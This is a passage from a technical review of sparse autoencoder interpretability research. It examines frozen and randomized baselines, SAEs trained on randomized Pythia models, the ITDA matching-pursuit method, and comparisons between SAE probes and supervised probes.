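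Another experiment tightened the limit for BatchTopK at layer 12. The second column gives the length of the trainable part of each atom.

| Minimum cosine with start | Free part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
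| Fully frozen, uniform | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The results support half of the hypothesis. Atoms do not have to move far, since even a free part of 0.31 recovers 62% of the explained variance lost by freezing the decoder, and a free part of 0.6 recovers 84%. But the movement matters, because without it explained variance falls to the level random atoms would reach and most of the ability to edit disappears. Small changes to 73,728 atoms can evidently hold a lot of information about the model, even when the atoms stay near their random starting points.

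The probing score, by contrast, drops as soon as the decoder is limited at all, then hardly changes as the limit gets stricter. The fully frozen decoder even scores slightly higher than the soft-frozen ones. A score that does not rise when the dictionary gets visibly better is a poor measure of what the dictionary has learned, as Korznikov and colleagues set out to show.

### An SAE with nothing learned but its sparsity

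All three baselines still train a large part of the SAE. Training updates the biases, the thresholds and whichever matrix is not frozen, as Shi and colleagues note in their survey. The scores of a frozen baseline therefore don't measure how well an SAE would do without any training.

Chanin's audit comes closest to an independent check. He made two damaged versions of a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 16,384 latents. The first kept the trained encoder but shuffled the atoms, so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. In the second, all the weights were random, and a single threshold was set for all latents so that about as many were active as in the original. He ran each version three times on a reduced set of SAEBench tests.

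| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

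The trained SAE beat the random one on every test. Only the gap in targeted probe perturbation is doubtful, because the trained SAE's score varied by 0.029 between runs. So the standard tests can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, but they work less well on SAEs in which only half of the parts, or only the smaller component of every atom, was trained.

The random SAE's scores also show where zero lies on these scales. A probing accuracy of 0.744 might pass for a weak but working SAE, as Chanin warns, when it is in fact what random projections give. In automated interpretability, 0.694 is close to the 71% that a judge would get by always answering "no". (The test by Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so their 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder has no such explanation.)

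Shuffling the decoder did not change the first three test scores, because they depend only on when latents fire, not on the decoder's atoms. Freezing the decoder can lower these scores only by changing what the encoder learns. High probing and interpretability scores for an SAE with random atoms are therefore weaker evidence against learned dictionaries than they appear, but they do undermine the common practice of citing such scores as evidence that an SAE's atoms are the right directions.

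### A criticism of the tests

Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion. In the abstract of the first version, they wrote that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and an accompanying summary called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". In the latest revision, they report the significance tests, ask readers to judge the gap on each score separately, and describe the findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their data support the later wording much better. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three frozen baselines alongside it.

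A related control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Heap (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also found similar interpretability scores for trained and randomized models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents are easy to describe but do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different seed.

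Other tests may separate learned atoms from frozen ones more sharply. Shi and colleagues point to an experiment by Makelov and co-authors on indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John). It scored dictionaries by their causal effect on the model under a sparsity limit, and a decoder frozen at its random starting values clearly differed from trained ones. Such a limit removes the main advantage of a large random dictionary, which can otherwise use more atoms to make up for how little each one explains. RAVEL's learned mask can copy any number of latents. Rerunning RAVEL with a cap on that number, for both the trained and the soft-frozen SAEs, would be an easy way to test whether their equal editing scores reflect equally good atoms.

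## SAEs trained on randomized models

Freezing parts of an SAE tests how much its scores depend on training the SAE. Another control is to train the SAE normally, but on a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so if an SAE scores as well on it as on the trained model, the score isn't evidence that the SAE found something the model learned. In the largest such test, automated interpretability scores were about the same for trained and random models. But the latents from the two were quite different, and a few other measures detect the difference.

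### Four altered versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison tested Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with four altered versions. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | Weights | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
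| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights from before training | the architecture and a fixed random embedding for each token |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | the scale of the trained weights and a fixed random embedding for each token |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | the same noise, except in the embeddings | also the similarities between tokens that the model learned |
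| Noise control | all trained weights, but a new random input vector every time a token occurs | everything the layers learned, but no information about which token came in |

They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens for each version, with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents. A language model then described 100 latents per SAE. They scored the descriptions by "fuzzing", in which a judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

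The trained model and the three random ones had similar scores at every size, while the noise control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues charted the overall scores and, for Pythia-6.9B, also listed the scores of two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer, 16 per version. The table gives the averages of these scores for the trained model and three of the altered versions. Token entropy is zero if a latent always activates on the same token and rises as the activations spread over more tokens.

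| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Randomized, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With so few latents, the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 is not meaningful. The differences in entropy are much larger and come mostly from the deeper layers. From layer 16 onwards, the trained model's latents have an average entropy of 0.52. Their average score is 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for the two randomized models, so the random models score higher, if anything, in the layers where the trained model has done the most processing.

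The main result doesn't seem to depend on how the SAEs were trained. It held with a billion training tokens on two of the models, and with expansion factors from 16 to 128 on a third. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active latents reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their interpretability scores were about the same. Scores did fall sharply in the deeper layers when the SAEs were trained on only a million tokens.

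The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its current title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, shifts the emphasis from the SAEs to the metrics. The revised conclusion makes the same shift and describes common SAE metrics as useful but insufficient.

### Why a latent for one token scores well in any model

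One latent in layer 28 of a randomized model activates only on the ampersand. Its description mentions the ampersand, so the judge only has to check whether the marked token is "&", and the latent gets a perfect score of 1.000. Another, in layer 24, activates only on "vegetables" and scores 0.960. This procedure requires only that the model give the token a recognizable vector, regardless of what the model does with the token.

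This also explains the noise control, in which "&" enters the model as a different random vector each time, so no latent can learn to recognize it. The control rules out the worst possibility, that the describing model and the judge give high scores to anything.

An average can hide the difference between the two kinds of model, because it combines the number of single-token latents with the quality of the others. Splitting the printed latents at an entropy of 0.15 separates the two:

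| | Trained | Two randomized versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with entropy up to 0.15 | 5 of 16 | 25 of 32 |
| Average score of these latents | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Average score of the rest | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The randomized models reach the same average because they have many more easy latents. Among the harder latents, the trained model scores higher, and a cutoff of 0.2 gives nearly the same gap. The sample is small, but the larger one plotted by Heap and colleagues shows the same pattern. A latent's score generally fell as its entropy rose in randomized models, but this link was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and a high score.

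For example, one latent in layer 20 of the trained model activates on the names of film stars, such as Angelina Jolie, Olivia Colman and Helena Bonham Carter. Its entropy is 0.639 and its score is 0.900. A latent from a randomized model has a similar score, 0.902, but activates on the fragment "uter" in both "commuter" and "Duterte", which are related only by spelling.

The evidence for learned structure is high entropy together with an accurate description of what a latent activates on. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction. The noise control has the highest entropy of all, because its latents activate on tokens with no common pattern.

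Individual scores can also be misleading. One latent in a randomized model has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946, although its strongest examples all contain the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and "découvrir". The passages used for scoring may have differed from the printed examples, but the high score is still hard to explain. Other scores are too low. A latent in layer 28 of the trained model activates on the company name Procter & Gamble in all five printed examples, but its description mentions only word fragments, and it scores 0.713. A person would have described it better, so at least some of the trained model's low scores in deep layers are due to poor descriptions by the describing model.

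### How the structure of text survives random layers

The structure that an SAE finds in a random model has to come from the text. Text is sparse in that each position holds one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and most topics and names are absent from most passages.

Random layers do little to remove information about the input token. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the token's embedding remains part of the sum. A feed-forward layer computes the same output whenever it gets the same input, so even with random weights it adds another vector that identifies the token. Only attention brings in information from other positions, so the activations for one token vary with context but cluster around a typical vector. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the vocabulary, which is more than enough to give each common token its own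 latent.

Heap and colleagues also suspect that random networks make activations look sparser than their input. They tested this on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation but no features. They trained SAEs on both kinds of data, before and after passing it through a random two-layer network. The SAEs needed much less activity to rebuild the data with features than the noise before the network, but nearly the same amount for both after it. This suggests that the output of a random network is fairly sparse regardless of the input. When they used word embeddings as input, both the embeddings and the matching noise became easier to rebuild sparsely after the random network.

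One likely reason is that a ReLU sets about half of the hidden units to zero for any given input. The output is then a non-negative sum of the remaining units' weight vectors, which is the same form as an SAE's reconstruction but far less sparse. These experiments measured only reconstruction and sparsity, so they explain why an SAE can reconstruct a random model's activations but don't show that the extra sparsity makes latents easier to describe. Token identity is enough to explain why the latents are easy to describe.

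If an SAE finds a latent for "vegetables" in a random model, the activations do contain that information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model computed it. A latent can reflect structure in the data, which almost any network would pass along, or structure in the model that comes only from training. An SAE is trained only on activations, which contain both kinds of structure.

### The same pattern in 2023

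Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control on their one-layer model. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix, which keeps the exact distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the latents activated on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them.

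The automated score was misleading here too, since the median latent scored higher in the shuffled model than in the trained one. To find out why, Bricken and colleagues excluded the latents whose 20 strongest examples all peaked on the same token. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as low as polysemantic neurons.

Human ratings of latents also favored the trained model from the start, as did a test of whether a latent's description predicts the tokens it promotes. In that test, latents from the shuffled model did no better than guessing. The test depends on the model's output weights, so a model with random output weights was bound to fail. That dependence also makes the test informative about the trained model, because the SAE had no access to the output weights during training. If a latent's effect on the output fits its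 description, the agreement can't come from the text alone.

### Is the score at fault, or the SAE?

Several people in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* argued that the result is a problem for the evaluation and only weak evidence against SAEs. (The "dead salmon" in the title refers to a brain-imaging study that raised doubts about much of that field.) One commenter was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse, and another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe.

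The evidence mostly supports them. Heap and colleagues found the abstract latents only in the trained model, and the 2023 check found a similar difference. A third case comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), which tested SAEs on models that read lists of moves in chess and Othello. The moves determine the position, so the researchers could check whether latents corresponded to facts such as a knight being on a particular square, without having a language model describe them. According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs did considerably better on the trained chess model than on one with random weights. This makes sense, because the position depends on the whole sequence of moves, and the latest token reveals only a small part of it.

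Another argument in the thread is less convincing. A commenter who had found a latent that tracks a token's position in the text claimed that no SAE would find one in a random model. But many transformers add a separate vector for each position to the input, so the activations contain the position whatever the weights are. Supporting this kind of claim would require looking for the latent in a randomized copy of the same model.

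Much of the case for SAEs rests on these scores, so faults in the scores are still a problem for it. A high average score does not show that the language model learned what the latents describe.

Better evidence would show both that the model computed the property and that the model uses it. A latent that responds to a concept across many different tokens is a good candidate for a computed property, but even random attention mixes neighboring tokens, so some broad latents, such as one for French text, could probably appear in a random model. The concept should therefore be noticeably easier to find in the trained model than in its randomized copy. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the latent and checking that the output changes as the description predicts. This test is not sufficient alone, since removing a latent for "vegetables" would affect a trained model's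 predictions even though the information came straight from the input.

Heap and colleagues recommend making randomized models a routine baseline. This requires training another SAE for every randomized version. In their setup, training took about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of Pythia-6.9B, compared with one hour for the smallest model.

The same control would be useful for the simpler decompositions. In the 2023 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, SAEs outperformed PCA and ICA by the most in the early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the token embeddings, and by the least in the final layer. Part of that lead may therefore come from SAEs being better at giving individual tokens their own latents. This is a real ability, but reading the text would provide the same information. Scoring PCA, ICA and SAEs on both a trained model and its randomized copy would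 show how much of the gap depends on what the model learned.

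## Dictionaries of stored activations read with matching pursuit

Of the simpler methods, inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) is the most similar to an SAE, because both describe an activation as a sum of a few atoms from an overcomplete dictionary. But ITDA's atoms are activations copied from the data, and a search procedure called matching pursuit replaces the trained encoder. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 Small takes about 8 minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. ITDA reconstructs activations better than the earliest kind of SAE on two small models, but much worse than SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

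### Matching pursuit and its variants

Finding the best combination of k atoms for an activation is intractable in general, so matching pursuit picks atoms one at a time. All atoms have length 1. The residual r, the part of the activation still unexplained, starts out equal to x, and every coefficient starts at zero. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of r with every atom and pick the atom with the largest one, ignoring the sign.
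2. Add that dot product to the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the same number, from r.

Each pick lowers the squared error by the square of the dot product, so the error never rises.

For example, if the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (1, 1), the dot products are 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit picks the second atom first. This gives the reconstruction (0.84, 1.12), the residual (0.16, −0.12) and a squared error of 0.04. It then picks the first atom with a coefficient of 0.16, which leaves the residual (0, −0.12) and a squared error of 0.0144.

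These two atoms could rebuild any point in the plane exactly. An error remains because the coefficient 1.4 was best only while the second atom was used alone, and the algorithm did not revise it after adding the first atom. More picks would alternate between the two atoms, and each would multiply the error by 0.36, the square of the cosine between them. Plain matching pursuit therefore converges slowly when atoms overlap a lot.

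Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by using least squares to refit all the chosen coefficients after every pick. In the example, it reaches coefficients of 0.25 and 1.25 after two picks, with no error left. But the refitting runs poorly on GPUs, so Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team recommended a compromise called gradient pursuit in a 2024 progress update. It adjusts all the chosen coefficients by one gradient step, which it can calculate from the dot products it already has.

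In the hexagon from the first section, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the true code at all six points if it may use only positive coefficients. If negative coefficients are allowed, as they are in ITDA, the algorithm rebuilds f₁ + f₂ perfectly as −1 times f₃. The code then uses f₃, which is absent from the input, instead of the two features that are present.

### Building the dictionary

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build the dictionary as they go through the data:

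1. Start with a few activations, such as the most frequent ones.
2. Decompose each new activation into a fixed number of atoms from the current dictionary.
3. If the squared error is above a threshold τ, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Label each atom with the prompt and the token it came from.

The fourth step is necessary because the algorithm processes activations in batches, so it can add two identical ones to the dictionary at the same time. Identical activations are common, since a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it. Every prompt that begins "Q:How" therefore produces the same vector at "How".

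The researcher sets τ, which determines the size of the dictionary. If τ is 0.03 in the example above, x is added to the dictionary when the algorithm may use only one atom, because the error is 0.04. With two atoms, the error falls to 0.0144 and x is not added.

With orthogonal matching pursuit and two atoms, x would not be added at any threshold, so the choice of variant changes the dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe plain matching pursuit in their text, but their pseudocode for building the dictionary calls orthogonal matching pursuit. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) describes ITDA's solver as gradient pursuit. These descriptions conflict, so it is worth checking the code before trying to reproduce the published dictionaries.

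### What a stored activation contains

A stored activation contains everything the model represented at one token, which is usually several features. A k-means centroid at least averages out whatever is specific to single activations, but ITDA does no averaging.

The order of the data also matters. Suppose features f₁ and f₂ sometimes occur alone and sometimes together, and ITDA processes f₁ + f₂ first and f₁ second. If it can use two atoms and refits their coefficients, it can rebuild f₂ exactly as the first atom minus the second, so f₂ never joins the dictionary. If f₁ and f₂ had come first, the dictionary would contain both features. Leask and colleagues suspect that the order of the training data could be very important for language models, but they did not test this.

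ITDA also doesn't subtract an offset from an activation before decomposing it. If all activations share a large common part, every atom contains it, so the atoms overlap strongly, which is when plain matching pursuit is slowest.

Shabalin and colleagues tried storing only the unexplained residual instead of the whole activation. They also tried limiting the dictionary's early growth and merging atoms with k-means afterwards. None of these changes significantly improved reconstruction accuracy for a given dictionary size. Residual atoms might still be easier to interpret, because the changes were judged by reconstruction.

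### Reconstruction and interpretability scores

Leask and colleagues built ITDAs for the residual streams of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used 1.2 million tokens, whereas the SAEs in the comparison were trained on hundreds of millions. They cut the ITDA dictionaries to a fixed size and measured the cross-entropy loss score, which compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction.

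On the Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs and worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the SAEs, and the paper doesn't explain why. Because the score is so lenient, a clear gap probably means a large loss in prediction quality. Gemma is the largest and most recent of the three models, so it is the best guide to how ITDA would do on current models.

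The evidence on interpretability is less clear. The paper's introduction describes ITDA's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs. Its discussion says that ITDA does worse than recent types such as TopK on reconstruction and interpretability, and often about as well as ReLU SAEs. The SAEBench results appear in an appendix as charts, and Leask and colleagues advise "strong caution" in reading them. They give several reasons:

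- Sparse probing selects the units with the largest activations, which means something different when coefficients can be negative.
- Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation make assumptions about the decoder that ITDA doesn't meet, so they left both out.
- Automated interpretability scoring works on ITDA without changes, but Heap's results on random models cast doubt on the score itself.

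These objections are sensible, but they make it hard to show that ITDA's atoms are as interpretable as SAE latents. In *ICA Lens*, ITDA scored below ICA on sparse probing.

Shabalin and colleagues tested ITDA on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, and found that it generally reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. But they trained the SAEs on only 30 million tokens, far fewer than is usual for language models. They also whitened the inputs with PCA for the SAEs but not for ITDA, so the two methods minimized slightly different errors.

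On FLUX.1, ITDAs and SAEs had about equal automated interpretability scores, and MLP neurons generally scored lower. But when the researchers looked at the images, they found that ITDA atoms mostly responded to general properties such as colors and textures, while SAE latents captured more concrete objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference, which is important to anyone who wants to find or change particular objects.

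### Labels and coefficients in Llama 3.1

Because ITDAs need little data, Leask and colleagues could build them for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer GPU, using a dataset of a million activations. The largest model with open SAEs at the time had 27 billion parameters. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model has 17,939 atoms and uses 40 per activation. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, so the dictionary's expansion factor is only 2.2.

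The researchers did not run SAEBench on these models because collecting the activations would have required too many resources. Their evidence that the atoms are interpretable consists of three examples that they say they cherry-picked from the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Atom | Token in its label | Inputs with high coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "How", in a headline about a TV series | the token "How", especially at the start of a question |
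| 16990 | "surprising" | expressions of surprise, such as "astounds" |
| 17002 | "a", in an advertisement for homework help | offers of help, especially with studying |

The examples show that a stored activation can respond quite selectively, but not how many of the 17,939 do. None of the examples are from the 405-billion-parameter model.

The labels are one of ITDA's main attractions, since an SAE latent comes with no description. They are a good guide to the first two atoms, but the label for atom 17002 is misleading. A reader would think the atom is about the word "a", when it mostly responds to a topic. The labelled prompt also contains that topic, but the label doesn't show whether the token or its context matters.

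Both may matter for this atom. The appendix lists five inputs with coefficients above 2, and one is a sentence about software libraries that contains "a)" but has nothing to do with homework. Two others come from the same advertisement as the atom, so the atom was almost certain to match them. A label is therefore best treated as a first guess and checked against other inputs, as a description of an SAE latent would be.

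Negative coefficients are harder to interpret. Atom 50 has a coefficient of −3.6 in a sentence about a detox phase, nearly as large in magnitude as its highest listed value, 4.3 on "How", but the sentence is not an obvious opposite of "How". Leask and colleagues acknowledge that negative coefficients and small positive ones are difficult to interpret, but say that large negative ones make up only 0.000743% of the total. If that total includes all the zeros, large negative coefficients would be more common than the percentage suggests, at about one in every 300 non-zero coefficients, or one every seven or eight tokens.

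The appendix also shows how ITDA decomposes single tokens. For a token in a medical abstract about renal artery aneurysms, the largest coefficient (5.1) belongs to an atom from another medical text, about surgery to remove implants. The ninth largest (1.3) belongs to an atom from a question about return values in Python. Such matches are likely because atoms are mixed, and an atom only has to share some part of the remaining error.

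The three lists contain 23 or 24 atoms each, although the method makes 40 picks. All the listed coefficients are at least 0.48. The missing picks could have negative coefficients or be repeated picks of the same atom. If they are mostly negative, the lists leave out a substantial part of each code.

### Matching layers between models

ITDA's labels also make it possible to compare models. Two models trained from different random seeds represent the same text in unrelated coordinates, so researchers cannot compare their activations or SAE atoms directly. But each ITDA label consists of a prompt and a token, which are the same for both models. Leask and colleagues therefore build a dictionary for each model from the same text and measure similarity by dividing the number of labels the dictionaries share by the total number of distinct labels in both.

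They tested this on five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different seed. For every layer in one copy, the method picks the most similar layer in another copy, and the choice is correct if the two layers have the same position. The table gives the accuracy of ITDA and four alternatives.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
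| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |

SVCCA and CKA are standard measures of how similar two sets of activations are. Relative representations describe each activation by its cosine similarities to a fixed random set of other activations, so they are the fairest comparison for ITDA. On GPT-2 Small, ITDA beats them by only 0.01, or about three more layers matched correctly. On GPT-2 Medium, the lead is large enough to suggest that choosing the stored activations by their error helps.

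The measure can also distinguish between the two sizes of GPT-2. With the dictionaries from all layers combined, two copies of the same size scored 0.56 to 0.59, and copies of different sizes scored 0.46 to 0.47. If the dictionaries contain the same number of atoms, these scores mean that copies of the same size share about 73% of their atoms and copies of different sizes share about 63%.

Leask and colleagues ask readers to give these results more weight than the SAEBench scores. The results are good evidence for using ITDA to compare models, but they only weakly support using it to interpret a model, because the measure depends solely on which tokens the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Two dictionaries could share most of their labels even if none of their atoms corresponded to a single feature.

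### The cost of using the dictionary

An ITDA dictionary takes less computation to build than an SAE takes to train, but more to decompose each activation. To pick one atom from the Llama dictionary, matching pursuit computes dot products with all 17,939 atoms in 8,192 dimensions, which takes about 147 million multiplications. An SAE encoder with the same number of latents needs about as many to compute its whole code. A direct implementation of ITDA that picks 40 atoms needs about 5.9 billion, or 40 times as many.

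Running Llama takes roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, so ITDA would add about 8%. The extra computation is manageable for a few prompts, but the total becomes large when searching a large body of text or monitoring a model continuously.

Much of this work is avoidable because subtracting an atom from the residual changes every other atom's dot product by an amount that depends only on how much the two atoms overlap. A researcher can compute all the overlaps once and then update the dot products with 17,939 multiplications per pick, which brings the total computation close to that of a single encoder pass. The table of overlaps takes about 1.3 gigabytes for this dictionary but would take about 69 gigabytes for one with 131,072 atoms, so the shortcut works best for small dictionaries. The picks must still happen one after another, which GPUs handle less efficiently than a single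 large multiplication.

### Matching pursuit with learned atoms

Comparing ITDA with an SAE can't show whether a difference in scores comes from the atoms or the solver. Other experiments change only one of these at a time.

Smith kept the atoms of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit to compute the coefficients. On the MLP activations of a one-layer model, this recovered significantly more of the model's performance at a given L0 than the encoders did. A random dictionary of the same size did very poorly with the same solver, so the better solver did not make up for poor atoms. Results were similar at other places in the network and in larger models.

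ITDA reconstructs activations less well than TopK SAEs do, even though it uses a stronger solver and allows coefficients of either sign. Its atoms are therefore probably worse than its scores suggest. Running the same solver on stored atoms and SAE atoms, with the same dictionary size and L0, would directly measure the difference in atom quality, but Leask and colleagues did not include this test.

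Atoms can also be trained for use with matching pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced the MP-SAE, which has no encoder weights and learns its atoms by gradient descent on the error that remains after matching pursuit. Because that error falls with every pick, a researcher can change the number of picks after training. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found that MP-SAEs reconstructed images of handwritten digits better than four standard designs at every sparsity they tried. The early picks tended to be whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes.

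The results on language models are less encouraging. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0. The MP-SAEs explained more variance but were worse at sparse probing and suffered more from feature absorption. The two MP-SAEs that could vary the number of picks took about a day or more to train, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Chanin stresses that the analysis was not rigorous, but the pattern matches what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on synthetic data.

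Smith's post mentions a concern that may explain this pattern. A network is unlikely to run an iterative search to read its own features, so a powerful solver may find combinations of atoms that fit the activation well but that the network never uses. According to the post, this was partly why Anthropic's researchers chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning methods. Smith thought the problem was less likely to affect his own experiment because an SAE with an ordinary encoder had learned the atoms.

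*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the encoder with an iterative procedure. The procedure estimates the probability that each latent is active and keeps revising all the estimates, instead of committing to one atom at a time. Evidence for one latent can therefore lower the probability of another that overlaps with it. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the method outperformed all the SAEs tested in the paper on both sparse probing and RAVEL. The weaknesses of MP-SAEs may therefore come from greedy picking or from how they learn their atoms, rather than from iteration itself.

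Vafaii and colleagues also argue that a better solver is not enough without a better dictionary. They cite controlled experiments from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) in which replacing an SAE's encoder with an iterative solver did not close the gap in recovering the true features.

Their result also weakens the case for storing activations instead of learning atoms. With 524,000 latents, their method trained on about 6 million tokens and matched a set of public SAEs trained on 8 billion on sparse probing. *DB-KSVD* (2025) also combines matching pursuit with learned atoms, which it fits to about 2.6 million activations from the same layer. ITDA still uses fewer tokens, at 1.2 million, but if the new result holds up, learned dictionaries no longer need hundreds of times as much data.

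## Probing and steering: SAEs against methods that use the activations directly

The methods in the previous sections find directions without labelled examples. Many practical tasks specify the target in advance, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model talk about baseball. A researcher who has labelled examples of the target can fit a direction to it without a dictionary. In large tests published in 2025, SAEs mostly performed worse than directions fitted this way. Defenders of SAEs reply that the tests used badly chosen latents, or that the real strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody has labelled.

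### What labels make possible

The simplest supervised method is difference-in-means:

w = mean(x when the concept is present) − mean(x when it is absent)

The dot product w · x measures how strongly an activation x expresses the concept with direction w, and adding a multiple of w to x steers the model towards that concept. A linear probe also computes a dot product, but it gets w from logistic regression.

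A probe can use any direction in activation space, while an SAE offers a fixed list of directions. The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. An SAE could still help when labels are few or misleading. A probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights to fit, so with only 20 examples, many different settings of those weights classify every example correctly. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents has fewer ways to fit the examples without learning the concept, provided that some of those latents match it.

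ICA came close to public SAEs on the sparse probing scores in earlier sections, but those scores only compare dictionaries with one another, so they don't test this idea.

### A toolkit with and without SAEs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested it on 113 datasets, which the sae-probes benchmark later reused. Each dataset asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments used the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents. Five baselines used the raw activations:

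- logistic regression
- PCA regression, which fits a logistic regression to the leading principal components
- k-nearest neighbors, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

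With so many SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on almost any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then measured its test score. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. In ordinary conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

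They had expected SAEs to do better in four harder conditions:

- Data scarcity, with as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance, with between 5% and 95% of the examples positive.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Covariate shift, where the test examples differ in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. The toolkit test doesn't work for the other two because the validation data don't resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift.

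A latent that classifies well can fail under covariate shift. A single latent identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so it was closer to a detector for two English words than for the concept. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 on two datasets, much less than the drop caused by the shift.

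Sparser SAEs made worse probes. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones seemed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How a weak baseline can favor SAEs

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value across a prompt's tokens, and their baseline used the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations. Taking the maximum suits latents, which are each supposed to have a meaning, but makes little sense for the residual stream, which has no special axes.

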